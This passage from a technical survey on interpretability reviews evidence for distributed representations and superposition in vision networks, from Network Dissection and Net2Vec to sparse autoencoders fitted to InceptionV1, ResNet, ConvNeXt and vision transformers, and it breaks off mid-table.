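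A fair comparison between early and later layers would need a test that does not depend on having a name for what a channel responds to. Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves at many angles and curvatures, which are one model for such a test because they can reveal a second response even if it has no name. But the researchers found such tests laborious for the more abstract channels of later layers, which the comparison would have to include.

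## Concepts spread across many channels

Researchers can also start from a concept, such as a dog or a wheel, and test how many channels are needed to detect it. The concept has its own coordinate if one channel is enough, and a distributed representation if a weighted combination of many channels works much better. Superposition would produce a distributed representation, but so would several simpler arrangements.

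### Random directions and labelled segments

Early experiments disagreed about whether single channels are more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and in a small network for handwritten digits. For each channel $i$, they picked the held-out images with the largest value of $\phi(x) \cdot e_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector and $e_i$ is the channel's axis. They then replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and found that the top images were as coherent as before. In the digit network, the top images for one channel shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning belongs to the activation space as a whole rather than to its axes, but they judged the images by eye and gave no scores.

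Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used labels instead. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the collection. They enlarged the channel's map to the size of the image, marked the region above that value, and compared it with the region labelled as a given concept. The score is the intersection over union:

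$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region that channel $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled as concept $c$. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their area. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

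Bau and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, which has 256 channels. When they rotated the layer's activation vectors at random, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. In a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this by retraining the upper layers from scratch on the rotated and the unrotated activations. The two networks reached 51.7 and 51.9 per cent accuracy. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of matches between channels and concepts fell in both.

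Much of the disagreement comes from how many images each test considered. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images per direction. Zhou and colleagues found a direction in their rotated layer whose top image patches showed heads very consistently. Across the whole collection, however, the regions it marked matched the labelled heads less well than those marked by the best single channel. The cut-off magnifies small drops in score, because a direction that falls from 0.05 to 0.03 is no longer counted. So random directions can have coherent top images while channels match named concepts better over the whole collection. That fits the privileged basis one would expect after a ReLU.

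However, neither experiment searched for the best direction for a concept. A random direction mixes all 256 channels in arbitrary proportions, so a channel can easily outperform it and still detect the concept poorly.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a variant of AlexNet with 768 channels in that layer instead of 256. Its accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, and many more concepts had detectors. This is consistent with concepts having shared channels because there were too few of them. But a layer three times as wide also has three times as many channels that could match a concept, so the result is only suggestive.

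### A learned weight for every channel

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) searched for the best direction for each concept. They reasoned that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to recognise in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must rely on combinations of channels. Most of their results come from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and probed with Broden images.

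One task was to outline a concept in an image, for the 682 concepts with suitable pixel labels. Fong and Vedaldi kept the 0.5 per cent threshold, so that each channel yields a map of ones and zeros. For each concept they then learned one weight per channel and added up the weighted maps:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the map of channel $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted outline if this value exceeds 0.5. Only the weights in this sum were trained, while the network stayed frozen. A single channel is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. The best channel for each concept was chosen on training images, and both methods were scored on held-out images.

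The other task was to decide whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image, for 1,189 concepts. They averaged each channel over all positions and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. To test how well a few channels could do this, they kept only the $F$ channels with the largest absolute weights and refitted the classifier.

At every depth, all channels together scored at least as well as the best single channel for most concepts. The table gives the percentages.

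| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Detecting | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

Results improved by up to a factor of four even for colours, which one might expect to have their own channels. Fong and Vedaldi compared several networks and reported a two- to fourfold improvement for those trained with labels and a five- to sixfold improvement for self-supervised ones.

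The exceptions are probably not concepts with dedicated channels. In the detection task, a single channel outperformed the combination for 133 concepts in conv5. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images and all but one had fewer than 100, too few to fit 256 weights. In the outlining task, many of the exceptions were objects covering less than 1 per cent of the image.

A few channels often do nearly as well as all of them. In conv5, detection scores levelled off at about 50 channels for most kinds of concept and at about 15 for scenes. Outlining scores peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, scores fell when more channels were available, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to unstable training. The number of channels a network appears to use for a concept therefore depends on the task and the fitting procedure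 as well as on the network.

The channels in a combination are mostly partial detectors of the concept. For about 80 per cent of concepts, from conv3 upwards, channels' individual scores correlated significantly with their positive weights in the combination. The best single channel for dogs missed the animal completely in many images because its activation never rose above the threshold. The weighted combination gave recognisable outlines even in the lowest-scoring tenth of the images where it scored above zero.

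The outlining score can be too high because Fong and Vedaldi trained and tested each weighting only on images that contain the concept. A dog detector that also marked every sheep would lose points only on dog images that also contained sheep. The detection task doesn't have this flaw, because half of its test images lack the concept, and combinations of channels outperformed single channels there too.

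They also counted how many concepts each channel serves. About 15 per cent of the channels in conv1 were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, and for at least 30 in the detection task. In almost every layer, a substantial share of the channels were not the best for any concept. Some sharing is unavoidable because, with 64 channels and 682 concepts, the average channel must be the best for 10.7 of them, however badly it detects them. In other cases, the concepts have a property in common. For example, channel 66 of conv5 detects sheep, horses and cows well, apparently because it responds to the torsos of grazing animals.

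### Formulas for a channel

If channels such as the torso detector are common, describing channels with single words will make many of them look more mixed than they are. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, addressed this by describing each channel with a logical formula. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on images of places, using the same threshold and score as Bau and colleagues. Their search starts with single labels, combines them with others using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

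For one channel, the best single label is "bullring", which scores 0.05. A formula with three labels scores 0.12, and one with ten scores 0.17 by adding tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds and excluding football fields. Across the layer, the average score rises from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten.

Part of this rise comes from the method itself, because the search adopts a longer formula only when it scores higher. The scores also remain low. A score of 0.099 means that a marked region and a labelled region of equal size share about 18 per cent of their area. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search may miss the best formula, so some channels may have a better description.

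Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen channels. They judged 31 per cent to be polysemantic and the rest to detect a meaningful combination of concepts. In 28 of the meaningful cases, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, but the images did. One such channel had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Had they judged by the words alone, they would have counted those 28 channels, more than a fifth of the sample, as polysemantic.

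### Channels against learned directions

Network Dissection compared channels with random directions, and channels won. Later studies compared them with directions fitted to the activations, and channels lost.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) clustered activation vectors and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by the average similarity of its top five images, using a standard perceptual measure. To validate this score, they used it to predict people's choices in an earlier experiment. The predictions were moderately good for the early layers of a ResNet-50, reaching up to 0.71 where 0.5 is guessing, but worse for later layers. They therefore concentrated on an early layer with 256 channels, in a ResNet-50 trained on small pictures in ten categories.

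Cluster directions scored higher there than both channels and directions from a sparse autoencoder, whether 128, 256 or 512 cluster directions were fitted. But the centre of a cluster points towards images with similar activations, so its top images ought to resemble each other in almost any network. Klindt and colleagues found that cluster directions also scored higher than channels in untrained networks, so an advantage over channels doesn't prove that the directions correspond to anything the network has learned.

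In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used three experiments with 481 participants to compare channels with directions in ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel or direction and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two further images belonged with the strong group. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

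For each of 80 channels per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activate the channel most and fitted a small dictionary to the activations of its layer. The dictionary approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of ten directions with no negative entries. The researchers then picked the direction that was most often the strongest on those images.

The task has an unintended shortcut. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, a participant can reject the query with a monkey in it without noticing what the strong group has in common. In the last two experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories, though they concede that this only partly solved the problem. The percentages of correct answers were:

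| Network | Categories matched | Single channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Learned directions had a modest advantage over single channels, with which people still did fairly well. The advantage grew with depth in both networks. This fits the suspicion that later layers have more polysemantic channels, although patterns in later layers may also be easier to recognise once isolated.

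The rule for choosing directions favours them in this comparison. If a channel responds to dogs in 200 of its top images and to cars in the other 100, the dictionary can assign the two groups to different directions, and the rule then keeps the one for dogs. This makes the participants' task easier because they no longer see the car images. The result is evidence that the channel's top images fall into separable groups, as other methods had also suggested. It does not indicate how many features there are, since each dictionary has only ten directions in a layer with up to 2,048 channels.

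Colin and colleagues go further and conclude that ResNet-50 has more superposition than VGG16. They base this on how widely each direction $d$ spreads over the $p$ channels of its layer, which they measure with Hoyer's index:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

The index is 1 for a direction that lies on one channel and 0 for one that weights all channels equally. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which in a layer of 512 channels correspond to an equal spread over about 195 and 166 channels. Directions in both networks are clearly distributed, but the index cannot show which network has more features per channel. A network with fewer features than channels would also score low if each feature were spread over many channels. Since these directions have no negative entries, ten of them spread this widely must overlap, so they cannot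 all be perpendicular. However, overlap among ten directions is far from enough to show that a network has more features than channels.

### One concept, several directions

All these methods assign one direction to a concept or a channel. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, tested whether a concept has only one direction. They fitted a weighting much like Net2Vec's to a single image at a time, so each picture of a car gives its own vector for "car against this background". They then looked at how the vectors cluster in six networks, including vision transformers.

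The vectors for one word often form several clusters. Nearby cars and distant cars can fall into different clusters. In an early encoder layer of DETR, a transformer that locates objects, some vectors for cars, buses and trucks lie close together. A single vector fitted to the whole collection averages these clusters. According to Mikriukov and colleagues, 50 to 100 training images are enough to make the smaller clusters disappear.

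This offers a simpler explanation for some of Net2Vec's results. If one set of channels detects distant cars and another detects nearby ones, a weighting for "car" will need both sets, even though each kind of car may involve only a few channels. The number of clusters also doesn't measure the number of features, because a vector fitted to one image partly reflects what distinguishes the car from the particular road or car park in that image. Mikriukov and colleagues note that their vectors capture this background bias.

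### From a distributed concept to superposition

Suppose the best weighting for "dog" uses forty channels. The weights show how to read the concept, which may differ from how the network writes it. For example, if channel 1 holds the value of "wheel" plus that of "shadow", and channel 2 holds only "shadow", the best way to read "wheel" is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1. Channel 2 gets a weight of −1 even though the network writes nothing about wheels there.

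The network may also use forty channels because dogs have many visible parts. If separate monosemantic channels detect muzzles, ears, paws and fur, a good dog detector will combine them all. Fong and Vedaldi's vectors give some support to this explanation. In the detection task, the vectors closest to the "dog" vector were those for "muzzle" and "paw", with cosines of 0.73 and 0.65.

An essay from Anthropic on distributed representations calls this kind of arrangement composition and distinguishes it from superposition. For example, a layer might have four channels for colours and four for shapes. A red circle activates two channels, and each channel takes part in four coloured shapes. If only one coloured shape is present, sixteen simple classifiers can recognise all sixteen combinations, each by adding one colour channel and one shape channel and checking that the sum exceeds 1.5. The layer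 then has twice as many readable concepts as channels, but the simplest account of it has eight features at right angles. The rotated pair of features described earlier is another distributed representation without interference.

Correlated labels make the count harder still. For $d$ concepts whose values are uncorrelated, the shares of variance that linear decoders can recover from $m$ channels obey

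$$R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_d^2 \le m$$

The two features sharing one channel in Shi and colleagues' example reach this limit, at one half each. For 682 uncorrelated concepts and 256 channels, the average could not exceed 0.38. If linear decoders averaged well above this on a real set of labels, the labels would have to be correlated, as "bedroom", "headboard" and "pillow" are. The limit does not apply to scores such as intersection over union or classification accuracy, so it does not directly constrain Net2Vec's results.

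A decoder can also find information that the network never uses, as the gap in untrained networks suggests. Colin and colleagues found that small changes along their directions affect the output at least as much as small changes in the matching channels. This is some evidence that the network uses the directions, but it does not show that later layers treat each one as a unit. Fong and Vedaldi did not test whether AlexNet's classifications depend on the directions they found.

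To show superposition and not only distributed concepts, an experiment would need to apply the interference check and causal tests described earlier to more concepts than the layer has channels. The concepts would also have to vary independently, so the test images would have to separate things that usually occur together, for instance by showing a headboard in a shop window instead of a bedroom. Labelled images are unlikely to supply enough concepts. Broden has 1,197, many of them closely related, while the last layers of ResNet-50 have 2,048 channels.

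## Sparse dictionaries fitted to convolutional networks

Researchers fit a sparse dictionary without labels, then look at what each latent responds to. Most of the detailed work on convolutional networks is on InceptionV1, because researchers can check the latents against an earlier, handmade catalogue of many of its channels.

### Why the size of the dictionary matters

Several older methods also rebuild activation vectors from learned directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat them as versions of one problem. If the rows of $A$ are activation vectors, the rows of $D$ are dictionary directions and $Z$ holds the weights, each method minimises

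$$\lVert A - ZD \rVert^2$$

under its own constraints. ACE allows each vector only one direction, which amounts to clustering. ICE requires the directions to be at right angles. CRAFT, a method for explaining image classifiers, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which forbids negative numbers in both $Z$ and $D$. A sparse autoencoder limits how many weights can be active at once and computes them with an encoder.

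CRAFT's non-negativity constraint suits layers that follow a ReLU, where activations are also non-negative. Because the directions can then only add and not cancel, each tends to describe a part of what is in the image. The ten-direction dictionaries of Colin and colleagues are of the same kind.

A dictionary with fewer directions than the layer has channels cannot test for superposition. If the layer represents more features than it has channels, such a dictionary must merge some features or leave them out, so it looks much like one fitted to a layer with few features. Enlarging a non-negative factorisation does not help by itself, because once it has as many directions as there are channels, it can rebuild every vector exactly by using the channel axes as directions and the channel values as weights. A larger dictionary is informative only if a limit on the number or size of the weights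 rules out this solution.

### Which activation vectors to use

Mixed3b, the last of InceptionV1's five early layers, produces an activation vector at each position in a 28 by 28 grid. Over ImageNet's training set, this gives about a billion vectors, many of which come from neighbouring positions and are nearly alike. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled ten positions per image, or about 13 million vectors per layer, and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion vectors by repeating the sample several hundred times.

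Most positions in an image show background and produce small activations, so Gorton made the chance of picking a position proportional to the length of its activation vector. If an image had one vector of length 20 and eighty of length 1, the long one would be picked a fifth of the time instead of about one time in eighty. This saves computation, but training then puts less weight on features that occur only weakly or in backgrounds.

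From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs into one activation vector. Gorton expected the network to compute each feature in the branch whose filter size suits it best, and so fitted each of the main dictionaries for these layers to a single branch.

| Layer | Channels used | Expansion factor | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | All | 2 | 0.0000001 |
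| conv2d1 | All | 4 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | All | 4 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |

The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 channels, so its dictionary has 768 latents. Gorton also corrected a widely used copy of InceptionV1, in which a normalisation step differed enough from the original to change the network's behaviour. Without that correction, comparisons with the older catalogue of channels would have been unreliable.

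### What the early latents respond to

Gorton interpreted latents using feature visualisation and photographs sampled from ten equal intervals between zero and each latent's highest activation. This is a better check than looking only at the most strongly activating images, because a second meaning may appear only at moderate activations.

One example is channel 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not place in any of their families. In Gorton's dictionary, it contributes to latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast, and for complex Gabor filters, which detect stripes or edges of one orientation largely regardless of their exact position. Channel 44 contributes most to latent 196, which responds fairly consistently to one kind of brightness gradient.

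Channel 376 of mixed3b is less puzzling. It responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The dictionary splits it into two latents with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries.

These examples suggest that the dictionary describes the layer more clearly than its channels do. They are weaker evidence for superposition, because a sparse autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from a few directions and so will split up almost any channel. Channel 44 might instead detect a single odd pattern that the dictionary has split into familiar pieces.

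Gorton presents this 2024 workshop paper as a very early report. The paper describes its examples as representative of a wider trend but does not defend that claim systematically. It does not report the share of latents that are interpretable, the reconstruction error or the L0. It also does not include a dictionary fitted to an untrained network, which matters because Klindt and colleagues found that fitted directions can score higher than channels even in untrained networks.

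### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

The strongest results in the study concern curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, had examined ten channels of mixed3b that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Clean curves are rare in photographs, and nobody has labelled them by orientation or radius, so the researchers drew their own, varying both properties step by step. They measured each channel's response in standard deviations of its activation on ImageNet. Some of the drawings raised a channel 24 standard deviations above its average.

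A channel's response is highest at its preferred orientation and falls to roughly zero about 45 degrees away. Cammarata and colleagues plotted these responses around a circle, with orientation as the angle and activation as the distance from the centre. The plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers partly attribute the gaps to "double curve" channels in the same layer, which respond to curves of two very different orientations.

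Gorton ran the same test on the latents. Some closely matched the known curve channels, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps. The layer therefore carried clear information about those orientations in combinations of channels, which people had missed when inspecting channels one by one. The test is more objective than most because it uses graded drawings instead of someone's judgment of what a set of photographs has in common.

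It is less clear that each new latent corresponds to a new feature, because orientation is continuous. Suppose a layer represented the orientation $\theta$ of a curve with just four numbers, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. A weighted sum of these numbers gives

$$r_\varphi(\theta) = \cos(\theta - \varphi) + \cos 2(\theta - \varphi)$$

for any preferred orientation $\varphi$. The sum peaks when $\theta = \varphi$ and is positive only within 60 degrees of it, so after a ReLU it behaves like a tidy curve detector. Since $\varphi$ can take any value, one could read ten or a hundred such detectors from the same four dimensions. A dictionary with latents to spare could fill every gap in this way, even if the layer had no more features than dimensions.

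There is some evidence that InceptionV1 does something similar. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun, 2026) used a dictionary whose latents are grouped into blocks. The method limits how many blocks are active at once, but the latents within an active block can vary freely, so one block can describe a property with several dimensions. On drawings of curves, a single block followed the orientation smoothly through a full turn, while channels and ordinary SAE latents each responded to only part of that range.

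Within the block, one component peaked once per full rotation and another peaked twice, much like the cosines in the formula. Fel, Kowal and Byun think the component that peaks twice explains Olah and colleagues' earlier observation that some curve-detecting channels respond again when the curve is rotated by 180 degrees. Experiments on synthetic data in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* similarly suggest that a group of SAE latents can cover a whole curved surface, though no single latent does.

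The block method is designed to find properties with several dimensions, so its success does not prove that the network represents orientation as one unit. The result is also compatible with superposition, since the block for curves could overlap with the blocks for other properties. But it shows that the number of curve latents does not reliably indicate the number of features.

Gorton (2024) approached the same problem through symmetry in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. A crosscoder is a dictionary fitted jointly to several activation vectors, for example from different layers. Gorton instead used vectors from 32 versions of the same image (16 rotations and their mirror images). The encoder receives only the original image's vector, but the decoder has to predict all 32. Each latent's dictionary direction therefore has 32 parts, one per version, and rotating the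 latent amounts to rearranging these parts.

This gives a way to recognise latents that differ only in orientation. The similarity of latents $i$ and $j$ is the highest cosine between their directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ under any of the 32 transformations $g$:

$$S_{ij} = \max_g \cos\big(d_i,\, g(d_j)\big)$$

In mixed3b, the latents formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues described. A curve latent matched itself only after a full rotation and a line latent after half a rotation, as expected from their shapes. The latents of an ordinary dictionary separated less clearly into families, but Gorton compared those latents without allowing for rotation, so part of the difference comes from the method of comparison.

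### The double-curve channel

Channel 359 of mixed3b is one of the double-curve channels that may account for the gaps. Olah and colleagues had suspected it was polysemantic. In Gorton's dictionary, three latents put the most weight on it: one for curves of one orientation, one for curves of the other, and one that still responds to both.

Gorton suspected the third latent was an error of the autoencoder and fitted two more dictionaries with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent's highest activation fell, while the two single-curve latents' highest activations increased.

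A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose the first of three channels is the shared one, a left curve produces the activation vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a right curve produces (0.6, 0, 0.8). A dictionary can describe these vectors in two ways.

| Latents in the dictionary | Activations for a left curve | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left curve, right curve | Left 1 | 1 |
| Double curve (the shared channel), rest of left, rest of right | Double 0.6, rest of left 0.8 | 1.4 |

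Both descriptions rebuild the vectors exactly, but the one without a double-curve latent incurs a smaller penalty. A weak penalty may leave training stuck between the two, and a stronger one pushes it towards the description without that latent. As it moves, the double-curve latent's activation falls from 0.6 to 0 and the left-curve latent's grows from 0.8 to 1, which is the pattern Gorton found.

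The experiment is also evidence against the alternative that the double-curve latent stood for images containing both curves at once, because a higher penalty should then have favoured it. In the example, the two vectors add up to one of length 1.65, so a single latent could describe the pair with a penalty of 1.65, compared with 2 for two separate latents.

But the penalty would favor the sparser description regardless of what the network represents. Suppose InceptionV1 really had a feature for "a curve of either orientation" on the shared channel, and other features that distinguish left from right. The activation vectors would be the same, and a high enough penalty would still remove the double-curve latent. A penalty sweep therefore cannot distinguish an autoencoder error from a real feature that always occurs with others. The sweep also covers only three separately fitted dictionaries,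 so Gorton had to match the latents between them.

An intervention would be more informative. If a researcher added activation along the left-curve direction, the later channels that detect circles and spirals should react as they do to a drawn left curve, while adding activation along the double-curve direction should have no consistent effect on them. Even a clear result would show only that two features overlap, not that there are more features than channels.

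### Directions that cross branches

After the main experiments, Gorton fitted a dictionary to all branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each direction lay on the 5×5 channels, ignoring negative weights. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80 per cent. Curve latents were among the most concentrated, which agrees with earlier work on these branches, but many other latents seemed spread over several branches. This contradicted Gorton's assumption that a feature would stay within one branch.

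A dictionary fitted to a single branch can merge features that are distinct in the full layer. Suppose one feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), another has (0.71, 0, 0.71), and only the first channel belongs to the 5×5 branch. The two directions have an inner product of 0.5, so they can be distinguished in the full layer. In the 5×5 branch, both features raise the same channel, so no dictionary fitted to that branch alone could separate them.

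Gorton still considers the latents in the main study valid but expects single-branch dictionaries to miss others. The curve results are probably affected least, since curve latents lie mostly on the branch that the dictionary covered. The expansion factor looks smaller, however, when measured against the whole layer: the dictionary has 768 latents, which is eight times the number of channels in the branch but only 1.6 times the 480 channels in the layer.

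Gorton calls this spread cross-branch superposition, though the measurements show only a distributed representation. In either case, the practical remedy is to fit one dictionary jointly to the parallel branches. A crosscoder performs the same operation across layers, as an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series from Anthropic, points out.

### Later layers of InceptionV1

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, fitted whole-layer dictionaries to the five middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The expansion factor was 16, so the dictionary for a 512-channel layer had 8,192 latents, at most 32 of which could be active on one activation vector. Each dictionary processed about a billion such vectors.

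Bozoukov chose TopK autoencoders because ordinary ones often have many latents that never become active. To reduce the number of inactive latents further, the study used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. With shared weights, the encoder has to read each latent along its dictionary direction, which causes interference when directions overlap. An encoder with its own weights can read along a slightly different direction to avoid this interference.

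Bozoukov also sampled more strictly than Gorton, keeping only the ten longest vectors from each image. In layers with 196 positions, the dictionary was therefore never trained on the other 186 vectors.

The latents suggest that branches specialise in similar things from layer to layer. In mixed4a, latents concentrated on the 5×5 branch respond to complex geometric shapes. In the following layers, latents on that branch respond mostly to animals, at first in particular poses or parts of the picture and later to particular species. Colour latents in mixed4d are mostly on a 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a path through the 5×5 branches by removing the activation vector most related to one latent and finding what changed most in the next layer. The path ran from animals facing left and right in mixed4b, through an animal latent in mixed4c, to dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d.

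Bozoukov describes one latent on the path as specialised because about 40 per cent of its norm comes from 5×5 channels, which make up 64 of the 512 channels in mixed4c. The strength of this evidence depends on how the percentage was calculated. If it is the length of the 5×5 part divided by the length of the whole direction, a direction spread evenly over all channels would already reach $\sqrt{64/512}$, or about 35 per cent. If it is a share of the squared length, an even spread would give only 12.5 per cent, and the specialisation is much more convincing.

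Gorton has also fitted dictionaries to mixed5b, the last of these layers. According to Bozoukov, these dictionaries separated polysemantic channels into interpretable latents and revealed a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. In Gorton's early measurements, a small share of the mixed5b latents were strongly concentrated on the 5×5 branch, while most were more spread out. The curve test has no obvious equivalent in mixed5b.

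### ResNet and ConvNeXt

Fel, Lubana and colleagues conducted the main study that covers newer convolutional networks, fitting dictionaries to ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and three vision transformers. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 whose layer outputs can be negative, so CRAFT's factorisation does not apply to it unchanged. They used modified versions instead and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately than these did at the same sparsity. Their standard expansion factor was 5. For ConvNeXt, they used more than 60 million activation vectors from ImageNet and went through them 50 times.

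They also tested whether the dictionaries contain directions that the network is known to use. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per category, and a category's score depends on the activation along that vector. For each category, the researchers found the dictionary direction closest to its weight vector and computed the cosine between the two. They then averaged these cosines across categories, so the average would be 1 if every weight vector had an exact match.

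The comparison included a new type of autoencoder, the relaxed archetypal SAE. Each of its directions must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, apart from a small permitted deviation. The table gives the scores for the largest deviation tested.

| Network | Dictionary | 512 latents | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt | Relaxed archetypal | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
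| ResNet-50 | TopK | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Relaxed archetypal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The TopK scores are low. In 2,048 dimensions, 32,000 random directions would score about 0.09, so the TopK dictionary for ConvNeXt finds these vectors only modestly better than chance. Evidently, a dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations well without containing the directions that the classifier uses.

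The higher scores are not evidence for superposition either. ImageNet has 1,000 categories and these layers have 2,048 channels, so even a perfect match would involve fewer directions than the layer has dimensions. In ResNet-50, the archetypal dictionary scores as well with 512 latents, a quarter of the channel count, as with 32,000.

A further test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 kinds. The dictionary had one latent for each kind, and the score was how accurately the best latent indicated whether an object was present. In ResNet-50, a TopK dictionary averaged 82 per cent and an archetypal one 96 per cent. Always answering "absent" would be right 80 per cent of the time with 20 kinds of object and 56 per cent with 9. The archetypal dictionary clearly separates objects better, but with at most 20 latents, this test cannot show superposition, for the same reason that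 a small factorisation cannot.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary sparse autoencoders give noticeably different dictionaries when refitted from another random start. Some differences between Gorton's three dictionaries in the double-curve experiment may therefore come from the random start rather than the penalty.

Other studies apply dictionaries to narrower tasks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ConvNeXt to recognise aircraft and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations at spatial positions in its final stage. Several latents corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft. Besides inspecting images, Sharma blurred image patches and suppressed selected latents to measure the effect on the classifier's scores. But some latents remained polysemantic, and the localisation of parts was coarse.

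*SALVE* (2025) describes an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 512 values that ResNet-18 produces by averaging each channel over all positions. Averaging makes superposition harder to study because two features that never occur at the same position, such as a wheel and a patch of sky, can both be active in the averaged vector. The averaged vector is therefore usually less sparse than the vectors at individual positions.

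These studies are hard to compare because they judge their latents in different ways, and an automatic score may not solve the problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another in vision transformers. No equivalent of the synthetic-curve test exists yet for ResNet or ConvNeXt.

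## Sparse dictionaries fitted to vision transformers

Most sparse dictionaries for vision transformers are fitted to the residual stream, whose channels form at best a weakly privileged basis. Finding that latents are easier to interpret than channels is therefore weaker evidence of superposition in the residual stream than in activations after a ReLU.

### Choosing tokens and layers

A vision transformer has at least two kinds of activation vector, while a convolutional layer has one. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, fitted dictionaries to one of these kinds, the patch tokens. Each latent therefore has an activation for every square of the image, and shading the squares by these activations gives a heat map. For the DINOv2 model in that study, the map has 16 by 16 squares.

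Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, mainly used class tokens, which have no position in the image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. To find out what a class-token latent responds to, Olson and colleagues computed relevancy maps, which estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the latent's activation.

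A heat map over patch tokens shows where a latent is active, but the cause may lie elsewhere in the image. By the later layers, attention has mixed information between patches many times. A latent active on a patch of sky may respond to the sky or to the whole scene, and the second is more likely if that patch has one of the unusually large tokens described earlier. One way to tell local latents from global ones would be to paste the same square into a different photograph, where a local latent should keep roughly the same activation.

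*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) covered both kinds of token and every layer of a CLIP model. The four studies' set-ups differ considerably.

| Study | Transformer | Tokens | Position in the network | Size of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
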